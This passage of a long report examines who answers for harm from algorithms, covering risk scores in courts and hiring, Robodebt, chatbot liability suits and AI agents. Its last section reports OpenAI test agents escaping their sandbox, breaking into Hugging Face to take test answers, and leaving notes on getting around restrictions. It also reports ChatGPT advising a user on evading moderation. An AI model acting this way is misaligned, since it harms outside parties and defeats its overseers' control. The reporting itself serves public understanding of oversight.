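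- They must assess at least once a year whether the design of their services, including their recommenders, creates serious risks, for example to children, elections or mental health. They must then take reasonable steps to reduce those risks.
- They must pay for independent audits and explain how their algorithms work if regulators ask.

The European Commission can fine a large platform up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. In February 2026 it reached the preliminary view that TikTok's design was addictive and broke the Act. It objected to infinite scroll and autoplay, which were also at issue in Los Angeles, and to the highly personalised recommender, which Kuhl's instructions had largely protected. Under the Act, the Commission asks whether TikTok assessed the risk properly and did enough about it, and does not have to decide whether a recommendation is TikTok's speech or somebody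 else's.

These duties do less for someone who has already suffered harm. The fines do not go to victims. Users can claim compensation for a breach of the Act, but they have to prove their loss under national law. The platforms write the first version of their own risk assessments. The right to a feed without profiling only helps people who use it, and a company can make it inconvenient to use. In October 2025 a Dutch court ordered Meta to let users in the Netherlands choose such a feed easily and to save their choice, because Facebook and Instagram had been switching them back to the personalised one.

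## Scoring software in courts and hiring: when does advice become the decision?

Scoring software ranks people, much as a recommender ranks posts. A program estimates how likely someone is to commit another crime, repay a loan or suit a job, and a judge, bank or employer then decides what to do. The companies that produce these scores usually call them advice, which leaves the decision and the responsibility for it with the recipient. As with the dosing program on a busy ward, that description is doubtful if the recipient nearly always follows the score.

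### How a score reaches the person who decides

A developer collects past records of people, including outcomes such as whether each borrower repaid. The developer then uses a statistical method to find which characteristics went with which outcomes and to give each characteristic a weight. When a new person applies, the program uses those weights to produce a number.

COMPAS, from the American company Northpointe, is the best-known example in criminal justice. Corrections staff in Wisconsin enter information from a defendant's criminal file and an interview. The program produces a bar chart with three scores from one to ten, for the risk of misconduct before trial, of any new crime and of a new violent crime. Each score ranks the defendant against a comparison group, so an eight does not mean an 80 percent chance of reoffending. Staff attach the chart to the report that a judge reads before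 sentencing.

By then other people have made choices that affect the sentence. In 2016 ProPublica studied defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45 percent of Black defendants as medium or high risk, but only 23 percent of white defendants. Northpointe replied that people with the same score reoffended at similar rates whatever their race. Both claims could be true. Researchers later proved that if two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score generally cannot be fair in both senses, so its designer has to choose between them, and a judge who sees only three bars cannot undo that choice.

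### *Loomis*: one tool among others

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, a risk-scoring program, rated him high risk on all three of its risk scales. The judge told him that the assessment identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". He ruled out probation and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five under supervision.

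Loomis objected that he could not challenge a formula that Northpointe kept as a trade secret, and that the score described a group and not him. The state's highest court rejected his appeal in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), quoting an earlier decision that called COMPAS "merely one tool available to a court". Judges may consider a score, but they may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

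The court required every sentencing report with a COMPAS score to include five warnings:

- The maker has used trade secrecy to withhold how the program weighs each factor.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies suggest that the scores may disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk.
- The program compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet checked it against Wisconsin's own population.
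- Northpointe developed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The sentencing judge listed the risk assessment among his reasons for ruling out probation, which is hard to reconcile with these limits. The court accepted his later statement that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without the assessment. He may have been right, because Loomis had a long record, but a defendant can hardly disprove a judge's account of his own reasoning.

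Two justices who agreed with the result also had doubts. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack stressed that judges may "consider" a score but not "rely" on it, though it is hard to check which a judge has done. Justice Shirley Abrahamson recalled that the court had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and received few answers. Her colleagues had still refused to let Northpointe file a brief explaining it.

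In this case, calling COMPAS a tool kept the judge responsible for the sentence, and the software's maker, equivant, did not have to answer for anything. *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, the company's account of the case, presents the ruling as permission to keep using COMPAS "to aid judges".

### SCHUFA: the score as the decision

SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, made a similar argument and lost. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from the agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had scored her. It told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that its partners, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

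European data protection law restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that significantly affect someone. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to grant or refuse a contract. The rule could therefore cover scoring by SCHUFA, a German credit agency, even though banks made the final decision on loans. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

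The judges were worried about a gap in legal protection. If the score were only preparation for the bank's decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain it. The bank might have to explain its refusal, but it generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, so the applicant could be left without an explanation of it.

The ruling does not make every credit score a decision. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the Court relied on the referring court's account of how banks behave, and another lender might give a score less weight. The same score could then be a decision at one bank and advice at another, which is awkward for an agency that cannot see how its customers use it. Where the rule applies, the scoring is unlawful unless an exception covers it. The Court sent the case back to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law provides one, as the law firm Michalsons explains.

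In 2025 the same Court ruled on what an explanation must contain. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because of a credit score. The Court held that the company that produces such a score must describe, in terms the person can understand, how it used their data. Providing only a formula is not enough, and a company that claims trade secrecy must let a court or regulator weigh that claim.

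### *Mobley*: the vendor as the employer's agent

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and got none of them. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected within an hour. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging that its screening software discriminated by race, age and disability.

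Workday replied that it was a software vendor and that the discrimination laws did not cover it. Those laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco held that a company can count as an agent if employers hand it a traditional function such as rejecting applicants, whether it uses people or software to do the work. The agent is Workday, not its program, so the ruling is consistent with the principle that a program cannot be a legal agent.

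Lin distinguished Workday's products from ordinary office software. If an employer sorts workers by birth date in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker has not taken part in choosing whom to hire. Workday's software allegedly did take part, by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. The company's website helped Mobley's case by advertising "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward".

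She also imagined a vendor that secretly designs its product to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer who did not know this could not be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor were not liable either, apparently nobody would be. But American law also prohibits some practices that disadvantage a group without good reason, regardless of intent, so an employer could still face that kind of claim over software it did not understand.

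Lin dismissed Mobley's claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it had discriminated intentionally, but let the claims about unintended effects proceed. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed older applicants to join the age claim as a group. Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that in June 2026 Lin also let claims under California law proceed, as well as a claim that the software treats gaps in employment as a sign of disability. Workday denies discriminating and says its technology looks only at job qualifications.

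More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up that group and refuse wider class actions, calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday argues that each customer chooses which features to switch on and that there is no evidence its AI scored these applicants, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Lin will hear the request on 9 March 2027 (Mills, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, 2026). No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated. Court filings mention about 1.1 billion rejections made with Workday's software, but that figure alone does not separate rejections by an algorithm from those by a recruiter clicking a button.

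| Case | Who said the software only helps | What the court held | Who must answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Loomis* | The court itself | Judges may consider a score but not rest a sentence on it | The judge |
| SCHUFA | The credit agency | Scoring is a decision if lenders draw strongly on it | The agency, for the score |
| *Mobley* | The vendor | Applicants may sue the vendor as the employers' agent | Possibly the vendor, as well as employers |

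### Do people correct a wrong score?

The *Loomis* court relied on judges to notice when a score was misleading. Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with such scores in about 10 percent of cases. A low rate of disagreement doesn't prove that people are deferring to the software, because they should accept most scores if the scores are mostly right.

Which scores reviewers reject matters more than how many. Suppose a program gives 100 yes-or-no answers, 90 of them right, and reviewers reverse ten. If they choose those ten at random, they will on average correct one mistake and spoil nine right answers, leaving 82 right. If eight of the ten were mistakes, they will leave 96 right.

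Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that rely on a human in the loop, a person who must review or approve what a system does. He concluded from earlier experiments that people mostly cannot do this job. He also argued that the policies make flawed software look acceptable and let agencies shift blame to front-line staff. He proposed that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that people can oversee it.

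*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested how often experts catch a wrong score. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on a standard scale and showed them a suggested grade for each, supposedly from an AI. They had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists graded about 80 percent of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced graded 20 percent correctly and the most experienced 46 percent.

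In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on hiring. They asked 528 people to choose among job candidates, some of whom were equally qualified but of different races. Without AI, or with unbiased AI, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When the AI strongly favoured one group, participants followed its recommendations up to about 90 percent of the time. They were not professional recruiters, and they had little reason to resist the recommendations when candidates were equally good.

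Studies of real decisions are more encouraging. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) examined a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had made some risk scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, probably because they could also see the callers' allegations and the families' records.

*Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge received a pretrial risk score in randomly chosen cases. The score did not significantly improve the judge's bail decisions, but following it automatically would have produced worse decisions than the judge's. This qualifies Green's conclusion, since the judge was evidently doing more than approving the score, but it also raises the question of why the court needed the score.

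### Why keep scores as advice?

One answer is that many judges would do worse without risk scores. The *Loomis* court noted that decisions about treatment and supervision had often depended on a judge's intuition or an officer's usual practice. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) used New York bail records to estimate that an algorithm could jail up to 42 percent fewer defendants without increasing missed court dates. But that estimate came from a simulation with a purpose-built program, and the Dane County result is a reason not to assume that every score on the market is as good.

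Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that 90 percent of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10 percent did better. Better prediction may be a reason to let an algorithm decide, but prediction is only part of a judge's job. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that Virginia judges who received risk scores systematically showed leniency to young defendants, despite their high risk of reoffending. A judge may reasonably think that a 19-year-old deserves less punishment than a 40-year-old for the same crime, even if the 19-year-old is more likely to commit another.

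A named decision-maker also gives the affected person someone whose decision they can appeal. Loomis could read and challenge the judge's reasons, but not the formula. This protection is weaker when the decision-maker cannot explain the score either, as the SCHUFA case showed. It is also weaker when a reviewer has only a few seconds for each case, a problem similar to supervising a car that steers itself.

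### Robodebt: the debtor as the reviewer

Australia's government largely removed its own reviewers from a scheme later known as Robodebt. Welfare payments depended on the income that recipients had to report every two weeks. From 2015, a computer spread each recipient's annual income figure from the tax office evenly over the year, and the government compared the result with those reports.

Suppose a woman earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. She correctly reported no income while out of work. The computer divided her A$13,000 by 26 fortnights and assigned A$500 to each, so she appeared to have claimed too much. The government could demand the money back unless she proved otherwise, sometimes with payslips from years earlier, which in effect made her responsible for checking the computer's result.

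In 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. It later refunded hundreds of thousands of people, and in 2021 a judge approved a settlement worth another A$112 million. At that stage the government had not admitted liability or fully explained its actions.

A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses to testify, provided the explanation. In its 2023 report, it called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income in this way might be unlawful, but the proposal to cabinet did not mention the need for new legislation. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, recommended giving people a clear way to seek a review of automated government decisions and allowing independent experts to examine the rules behind them. A separate inquiry found in 2024 that 12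 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times. In 2025 the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million.

The computer had only divided by 26, so nobody could plausibly say that its results were unpredictable. Officials had chosen that calculation and decided to send out the results without checking them.

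## Chatbots: who answers for what the system says?

The officials behind Robodebt could have worked out in advance what their formula would do to any income record, but nobody at an AI company can do the same for a chatbot's answers. A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a *large language model*, a program that continues text. The company first trains the model on an enormous amount of writing, until it predicts well which fragment of text comes next. The company then adjusts the model with example answers and people's ratings, so that it replies politely and refuses some requests.

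When somebody types a question, the model gives each possible next fragment of text a probability, picks one partly at random, adds it to the text and repeats. Suppose several customers ask whether they can have a refund, and when the model reaches the word that decides the answer, it gives "can" a probability of 90 percent and "cannot" 10 percent. About one in ten of them will be told they cannot have a refund, although no employee chose either answer.

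People still influence what a chatbot says. The user's question sets the subject, a business that puts a chatbot on its website usually adds instructions and documents, and the maker's training largely determines how the model uses them. A chatbot also generates words, which a pen does not, although defenders of the chatbot Grok have compared Grok to a pen. Because several parties shape the answer, it is hard to say whose tool a chatbot is, if it is a tool.

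### The airline's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto, and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, discounts for people travelling because of a death in the family. According to the reply, customers who had already travelled could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply also linked to a page of the website stating that customers could not apply after travelling.

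Moffatt bought tickets there and back and applied within a week, but Air Canada refused. In February 2023, after Moffatt sent a screenshot, an employee admitted that the chatbot had provided "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. The airline still did not pay the difference in fare, so Moffatt took the claim without a lawyer to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small disputes.

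Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) observed that the airline never explained why. He wrote that it was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". He considered the chatbot just a part of the website, and Air Canada responsible for everything on it, whether the information came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

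The famous phrase is Rivers's summary, not the airline's own wording. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of the bill that bars the autonomy defence, nevertheless quotes a news report that attributes it to Air Canada. The airline's actual argument was broader and stranger, because it would also have excused the company for what its human staff told customers. Calling the chatbot an agent would not have helped the airline, since companies are ordinarily responsible for their agents.

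Rivers held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, a misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. He thought the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. Liability was not automatic, so a company with good evidence of testing and monitoring might have a stronger defence.

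He awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, 36.14 in interest and 125 in tribunal fees, for a total of 812.02. (He seems to have short-changed Moffatt by ten dollars. The two fares in his decision add up to $1,640.36, but he used $1,630.36.)

Barry Sookman's blog post *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats the ruling as going slightly beyond earlier law on pre-programmed tools, but it may not have gone beyond that law at all. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and Moffatt used the chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If the chatbot was following a script, the case is close to State Farm's, in which the computer did what the company's staff had set it up to do.

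### The lawyers' chatbot

Roberto Mata sued another airline, Avianca, in New York, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee during a flight. Avianca replied that he had sued too late. One of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had limited access to federal cases, so he used ChatGPT, which he assumed was "like a super search engine". He asked it for decisions that would help his client, and it generated summaries of cases that did not exist. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the court filing that cited them without reading any of the cases.

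Legal citations follow a fixed pattern of names, volume, page, court and year, so a program that predicts text can easily produce a convincing false one. The invented *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* had all these parts and a docket number from another case. ChatGPT answered yes when Schwartz asked whether *Varghese* was real.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge P. Kevin Castel saw "nothing inherently improper" in lawyers using a reliable AI tool, but said court rules give them a "gatekeeping role". In June 2023 he ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay a $5,000 penalty and to write to their client and every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

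Because Castel had raised the matter himself, he had to find bad faith to impose this penalty, and trusting ChatGPT would not have been enough. He based the finding largely on what the lawyers did after Avianca reported that it could not find the cases. Schwartz had looked for *Varghese* and failed to find it, but said nothing. LoDuca falsely told the court he was on vacation to get more time.

In both disputes the losing side had presented a chatbot's words as reliable, Air Canada to a customer and the lawyers to a judge. Treating the chatbot as a tool therefore placed responsibility on the deployer in *Moffatt* and on the user in *Mata*. The duty to check also differed, because Moffatt had no reason to distrust one part of the website, while lawyers are supposed to read the cases they cite. Neither ruling covers the maker's responsibility, because nobody had sued the maker.

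In Georgia, the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for libel after ChatGPT, answering a journalist's question about a lawsuit, falsely described him as an embezzler. He lost in 2025, partly because OpenAI had warned that answers could be wrong and because the journalist had not believed this one. Such warnings leave users to check the answers, which is reasonable for a journalist who can look up the lawsuit but much less so for a child in distress.

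### Five ways a maker can defend itself

Families and victims have sued makers over deaths and violence. In these cases the maker is usually also the deployer, because people were using the company's own app. Stan counted more than 20 lawsuits pending against OpenAI alone in June 2026, and Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more in October. The companies have several separate defences:

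- Misuse: the user broke the rules, or used the chatbot in a way that nobody could expect.
- No duty: the law did not require the maker to protect this person from this harm.
- No causation: the harm would have happened anyway, or another person's choice caused it.
- Protected speech: the First Amendment bars claims for damages over the chatbot's words.
- Not a product: the chatbot is a service or a source of ideas, so strict product liability does not apply.

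Of the maker's defenses, only misuse depends on treating the chatbot as the user's tool. The maker can win on any of the other defenses without anyone finding the user at fault, and the family may then have nobody left to sue.

### *Garcia*: speech or product?

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app where people chat with invented or imitated characters. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became addicted to it within months, withdrew from his family and fell in love with a character based on *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after a last exchange with that character. Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. She complained about sexual conversations, remarks about suicide and the app's design. For example, the app did not check ages, and many characters insisted that they were real people.

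Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protects speech that allegedly leads to a suicide, whether it comes from a song, a game or a chatbot. "The medium makes no difference", it wrote, according to Courthouse News. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* explains that the company also relied on its users' right to receive the chatbot's words. The company added that its app was a service, not a product, and that it had no special relationship with Sewell that would create a duty to protect him.

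In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* proceed. At that stage, she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. She accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, but said it had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". She was "not prepared" to hold that they were, which left the question open for later in the case.

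Conway drew on a remark by Justice Amy Coney Barrett in the *Moody* case about social media feeds. If a company writes an algorithm to remove posts that support a certain position, the algorithm carries out a human choice about what to express. If the company instead asks an AI to remove whatever is "hateful", it is less clear that any human has made that choice. On this reasoning, a maker that stresses how little it controls its chatbot weakens its claim to free speech.

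Critics of the ruling answer that people do make the choices. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, argues in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that developers train and fine-tune a model through "indisputably expressive decisions" to get the outputs they want. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also criticises Conway's decision. FIRE's argument resembles the tool view because it traces the chatbot's words back to people. It could protect makers from many lawsuits. But if the words express the developer's choices, the developer looks more like their author, and authors can be liable for libel and fraud. The argument from users' rights carries less of this risk, because readers can have a right to receive words whoever wrote them.

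Conway allowed Garcia to bring product claims over defects in the app, such as the missing age checks, but not over the ideas its characters expressed. Judge Kuhl drew a similar line between design and content in the trial over Instagram and YouTube. That line is harder to draw for a chatbot, because some of the design choices Garcia objected to consist of words, such as having characters type "Uhm" to seem nervous. A jury could easily separate an age check from a conversation, but would find it harder to separate a character's personality from what the character says.

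Conway also thought Garcia had sufficiently alleged that the company owed Sewell a duty of care. Garcia alleged that by releasing the app, the company had created a foreseeable risk that it was in a position to control. Under Florida law that can be enough to create a duty, even though the company did not have custody of Sewell the way a hospital has custody of a patient.

Google argued that it had not made or distributed the app. Conway let the claims against it continue because Garcia alleged that the underlying model began at Google and that Google supplied computing services tailored to the start-up's needs. In *Taamneh*, by contrast, the platforms had offered terrorists the same service as everyone else. Eric Goldman points out in his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the judge could not yet consider evidence of what Google had done about its employees'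 early warnings.

No higher court reviewed the ruling. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* notes that a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal at that stage. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) reports that Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October, and that Disney offered an opening bid of $20 million for a licence to Character.AI's technology. Anyone with an unsettled claim may now have to compete with other creditors while another company uses the same model.

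### *Raine*: a teenager's "misuse"

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They alleged that the chatbot had discussed methods with him, discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to draft a farewell note. They also alleged that OpenAI had rushed the model's safety testing.

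OpenAI answered in November that, to the extent anything had "caused" Adam's death, it was at least partly his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. Its terms barred under-18s from using the service without a parent's consent and barred everyone from using it for self-harm. It also disputed causation, saying that Adam had been at risk for years and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT the way OpenAI had programmed it to act.

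This argument comes closest to the "just a tool" defence, with Adam, the child who died, as the careless user. Its legal weakness is that misuse generally protects a maker only if the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. A chair manufacturer has to expect that people will stand on its chairs, even if it labels them "Do not stand". OpenAI plainly expected some users to talk about suicide, because it had trained ChatGPT to direct them to help. The 100 referrals support its claim to have taken care, but undermine the claim that Adam's use was unforeseeable.

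A jury could still assign him part of the blame under comparative fault, though the law generally judges a minor's conduct against that of other children the same age. As of early December 2026, there appears to have been no ruling on the misuse defence and no verdict.

### Two shootings and the duty to warn

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. One victim's widow sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had helped the gunman plan the attack. In 2026 OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what he was planning and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that she responded that the First Amendment does not protect the company from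 the suit. The motion still seems to be pending.

A survivor filed a second suit in August, as Sutton (2026) reports in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*. The state of Florida had sued OpenAI in June. Stan describes an 83-page complaint that also seeks to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

It is harder to claim that OpenAI could not have known in the case of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself on 10 February 2026. OpenAI had flagged and banned her account in June 2025 after she repeatedly described gun violence. Employees discussed whether to call the police and decided against it, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026) summarises. Despite the ban, she was using ChatGPT again that autumn. Victims and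 their families accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting her, and British Columbia is suing too.

OpenAI's motion to dismiss became public on 7 December. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) quotes OpenAI's argument that it does not have the "special duty to warn" that therapists have when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. California's Supreme Court created that duty in 1976, after a student told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman and then killed her. No court has yet ruled on OpenAI's motion, and Judge Jacqueline Corley has decided only that the public may read most of the conversations in the court file.

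A good reason not to give chatbot companies a therapist's duty to warn is that they would report many innocent people. Suppose that 500 of a company's 500 million users are planning violence, and that its software flags all of them but also one harmless user in 10,000. If the company reported everyone flagged, it would report about 50,000 innocent people to the police along with the 500. This argument is weaker for an account that employees have already read, discussed and banned. The families' complaint about that decision concerns what people at OpenAI knew and did, so it would be much the same if ChatGPT were a notebook that staff had read.

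OpenAI also disputes causation. It says ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. It also says she disliked a new version, said she would switch to another company's AI, and then cut her use by more than 90 percent. That drop helps OpenAI's case if she did her planning later or elsewhere. The refusals are evidence that the safeguards often worked, but so many refusals to one person are also a warning sign. *Mother Jones* has reported that ChatGPT nonetheless advised her on evading OpenAI's moderation and on making 3D-printed guns.

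Some plaintiffs have turned the comparison with professionals against the company. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by parents who say the chatbot in effect practised medicine without a licence by designing a schedule for reducing their daughter's anti-seizure medication. Their argument is close to the agent framing, but they use it to hold the chatbot's maker liable.

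### Does Section 230 cover text that the system writes?

Section 230, the law that shields platforms from many claims over users' posts, does not protect a company that is responsible even "in part" for creating the information. VandeHei and Allen write in *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that chatbot makers therefore probably cannot rely on it, since their own systems create the answers. At the Supreme Court's 2023 hearing on YouTube, Justice Gorsuch similarly suggested that an AI that writes poetry goes beyond selecting or digesting content. Two of the law's original sponsors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have also said that it does not cover generative AI.

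The lawyer Jess Miers, then at a technology trade group, argued the opposite in 2023. She said a chatbot produces nothing until a user prompts it and builds its answers from patterns in what other people have written, so it resembles a search engine's autocomplete more than an author. Courts have protected some text that software assembled. In 2016 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by Colin O'Kroley, whose name had appeared in a Google search result right after words about indecency with a child. Google's software had taken those words from a different case on the same web page.

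Miers's argument works best when a chatbot quotes or closely summarises a web page, or when a user supplies a lie and asks for a letter that repeats it. It does not work well for *Varghese*, because no person had ever written that the case existed. It is also hard to reconcile with FIRE's claim that a model's output carries its developers' expression. A maker that wants both protections would have to persuade courts both that the words came from other people and that they expressed the maker's own choices.

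## AI agents: who answers when nobody chose the act?

A chatbot's answer usually has no effect until somebody reads it and acts on it. An AI agent runs on the same kind of language model, but ordinary software carries out what the model writes. Someone gives the agent a goal and a set of actions, such as searching the web, running a program or submitting a form. The model writes an action, the software performs it and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there, sometimes for thousands of steps.

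An AI agent with access to an airline's payment system can pay a refund by mistake, while a chatbot can only promise one. The person who sets the agent's goal does not choose the steps and may never see most of them. Small risks add up over many steps. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, a task of 200 steps has about a 2 percent chance of including a harmful one. An agent can also act on computers whose owners have no connection with the company running the agent.

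### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an intruder got into some internal systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". Hugging Face did not yet know whose system it was and had reported the break-in to the FBI.

Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had been testing how well several models, including the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, could exploit security flaws. OpenAI had meant to keep the test isolated from the internet, but the models reached it. Nobody had told them to access Hugging Face, but according to OpenAI, they inferred that it might hold the answers to the test, then broke in and took them.

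Early reports suggested that one or two agents were involved in the attack on Hugging Face. METR, an AI research institute, later found that about 700 took part over six days, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. A human in the loop who spent ten seconds approving each event would have needed about 47 hours.

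OpenAI made these models, ran them and gave them their instructions. In most of the earlier disputes, a company could blame a customer, a driver or a supplier's program. Here there was no customer, so the main alternative to blaming OpenAI was to blame the models.

### Rogue models or a badly run test?

Parts of OpenAI's statement supported each account. OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" and said they had gone to "extreme lengths" to reach a narrow goal. But it also disclosed that it had deliberately left its usual safeguards off to measure the models' full abilities. The company wrote that it took seriously its responsibility to identify and prepare for risks. "Responsibility" here means having a job to do, and OpenAI did not discuss in the statement whether it owed Hugging Face anything.

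Many news reports emphasised the models' role. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* quotes two researchers who disagreed about that emphasis. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, thought it took some of the pressure off the company, since "it is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards". Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, said the AI "did this hack all by itself, as far as we can tell".

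Both can be right, because Shea-Blymyer was describing who chose the steps and Cools was describing who created the conditions. But Cools goes too far when he says the AI followed specific instructions, because OpenAI had asked for complex attacks within a test, and the attack on Hugging Face was outside that test.

The language became more dramatic in August, when Patel (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, wrote of "secret AI civilizations" that had formed inside OpenAI. An article in The Verge, *The rise of AI ‘civilizations’ and the fall of corporate responsibility*, responded that such wording can shift responsibility from a company to the AI it built. But Patel also describes many human decisions. He writes that OpenAI had trained a model to keep trying at tasks that seem impossible, and had sometimes accidentally given it tasks that really were impossible without internet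 access.

Lawyers who advise companies saw a failure of governance. Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents* says OpenAI took about ten days after the agents escaped to discover that they were its own. It also cites a Reuters report that in earlier testing an agent had left notes for later versions on how to get around OpenAI's restrictions. The firm advises companies to treat agents like critical infrastructure, limiting what they can reach and keeping logs that let investigators reconstruct what they did. The firm sells such advice, so it has an interest in this reading, but OpenAI's own technical report supports it. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

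It is harder to judge how fully OpenAI has explained itself. It published that report and let outsiders investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices over six days and focused mostly on one week in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked for the complete records of what the agents had done and for $100 million worth of computing power. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reported later in July that OpenAI had agreed to neither. KQED found that California's new law on advanced AI did not require OpenAI to report the hack.

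### The gap in hacking law

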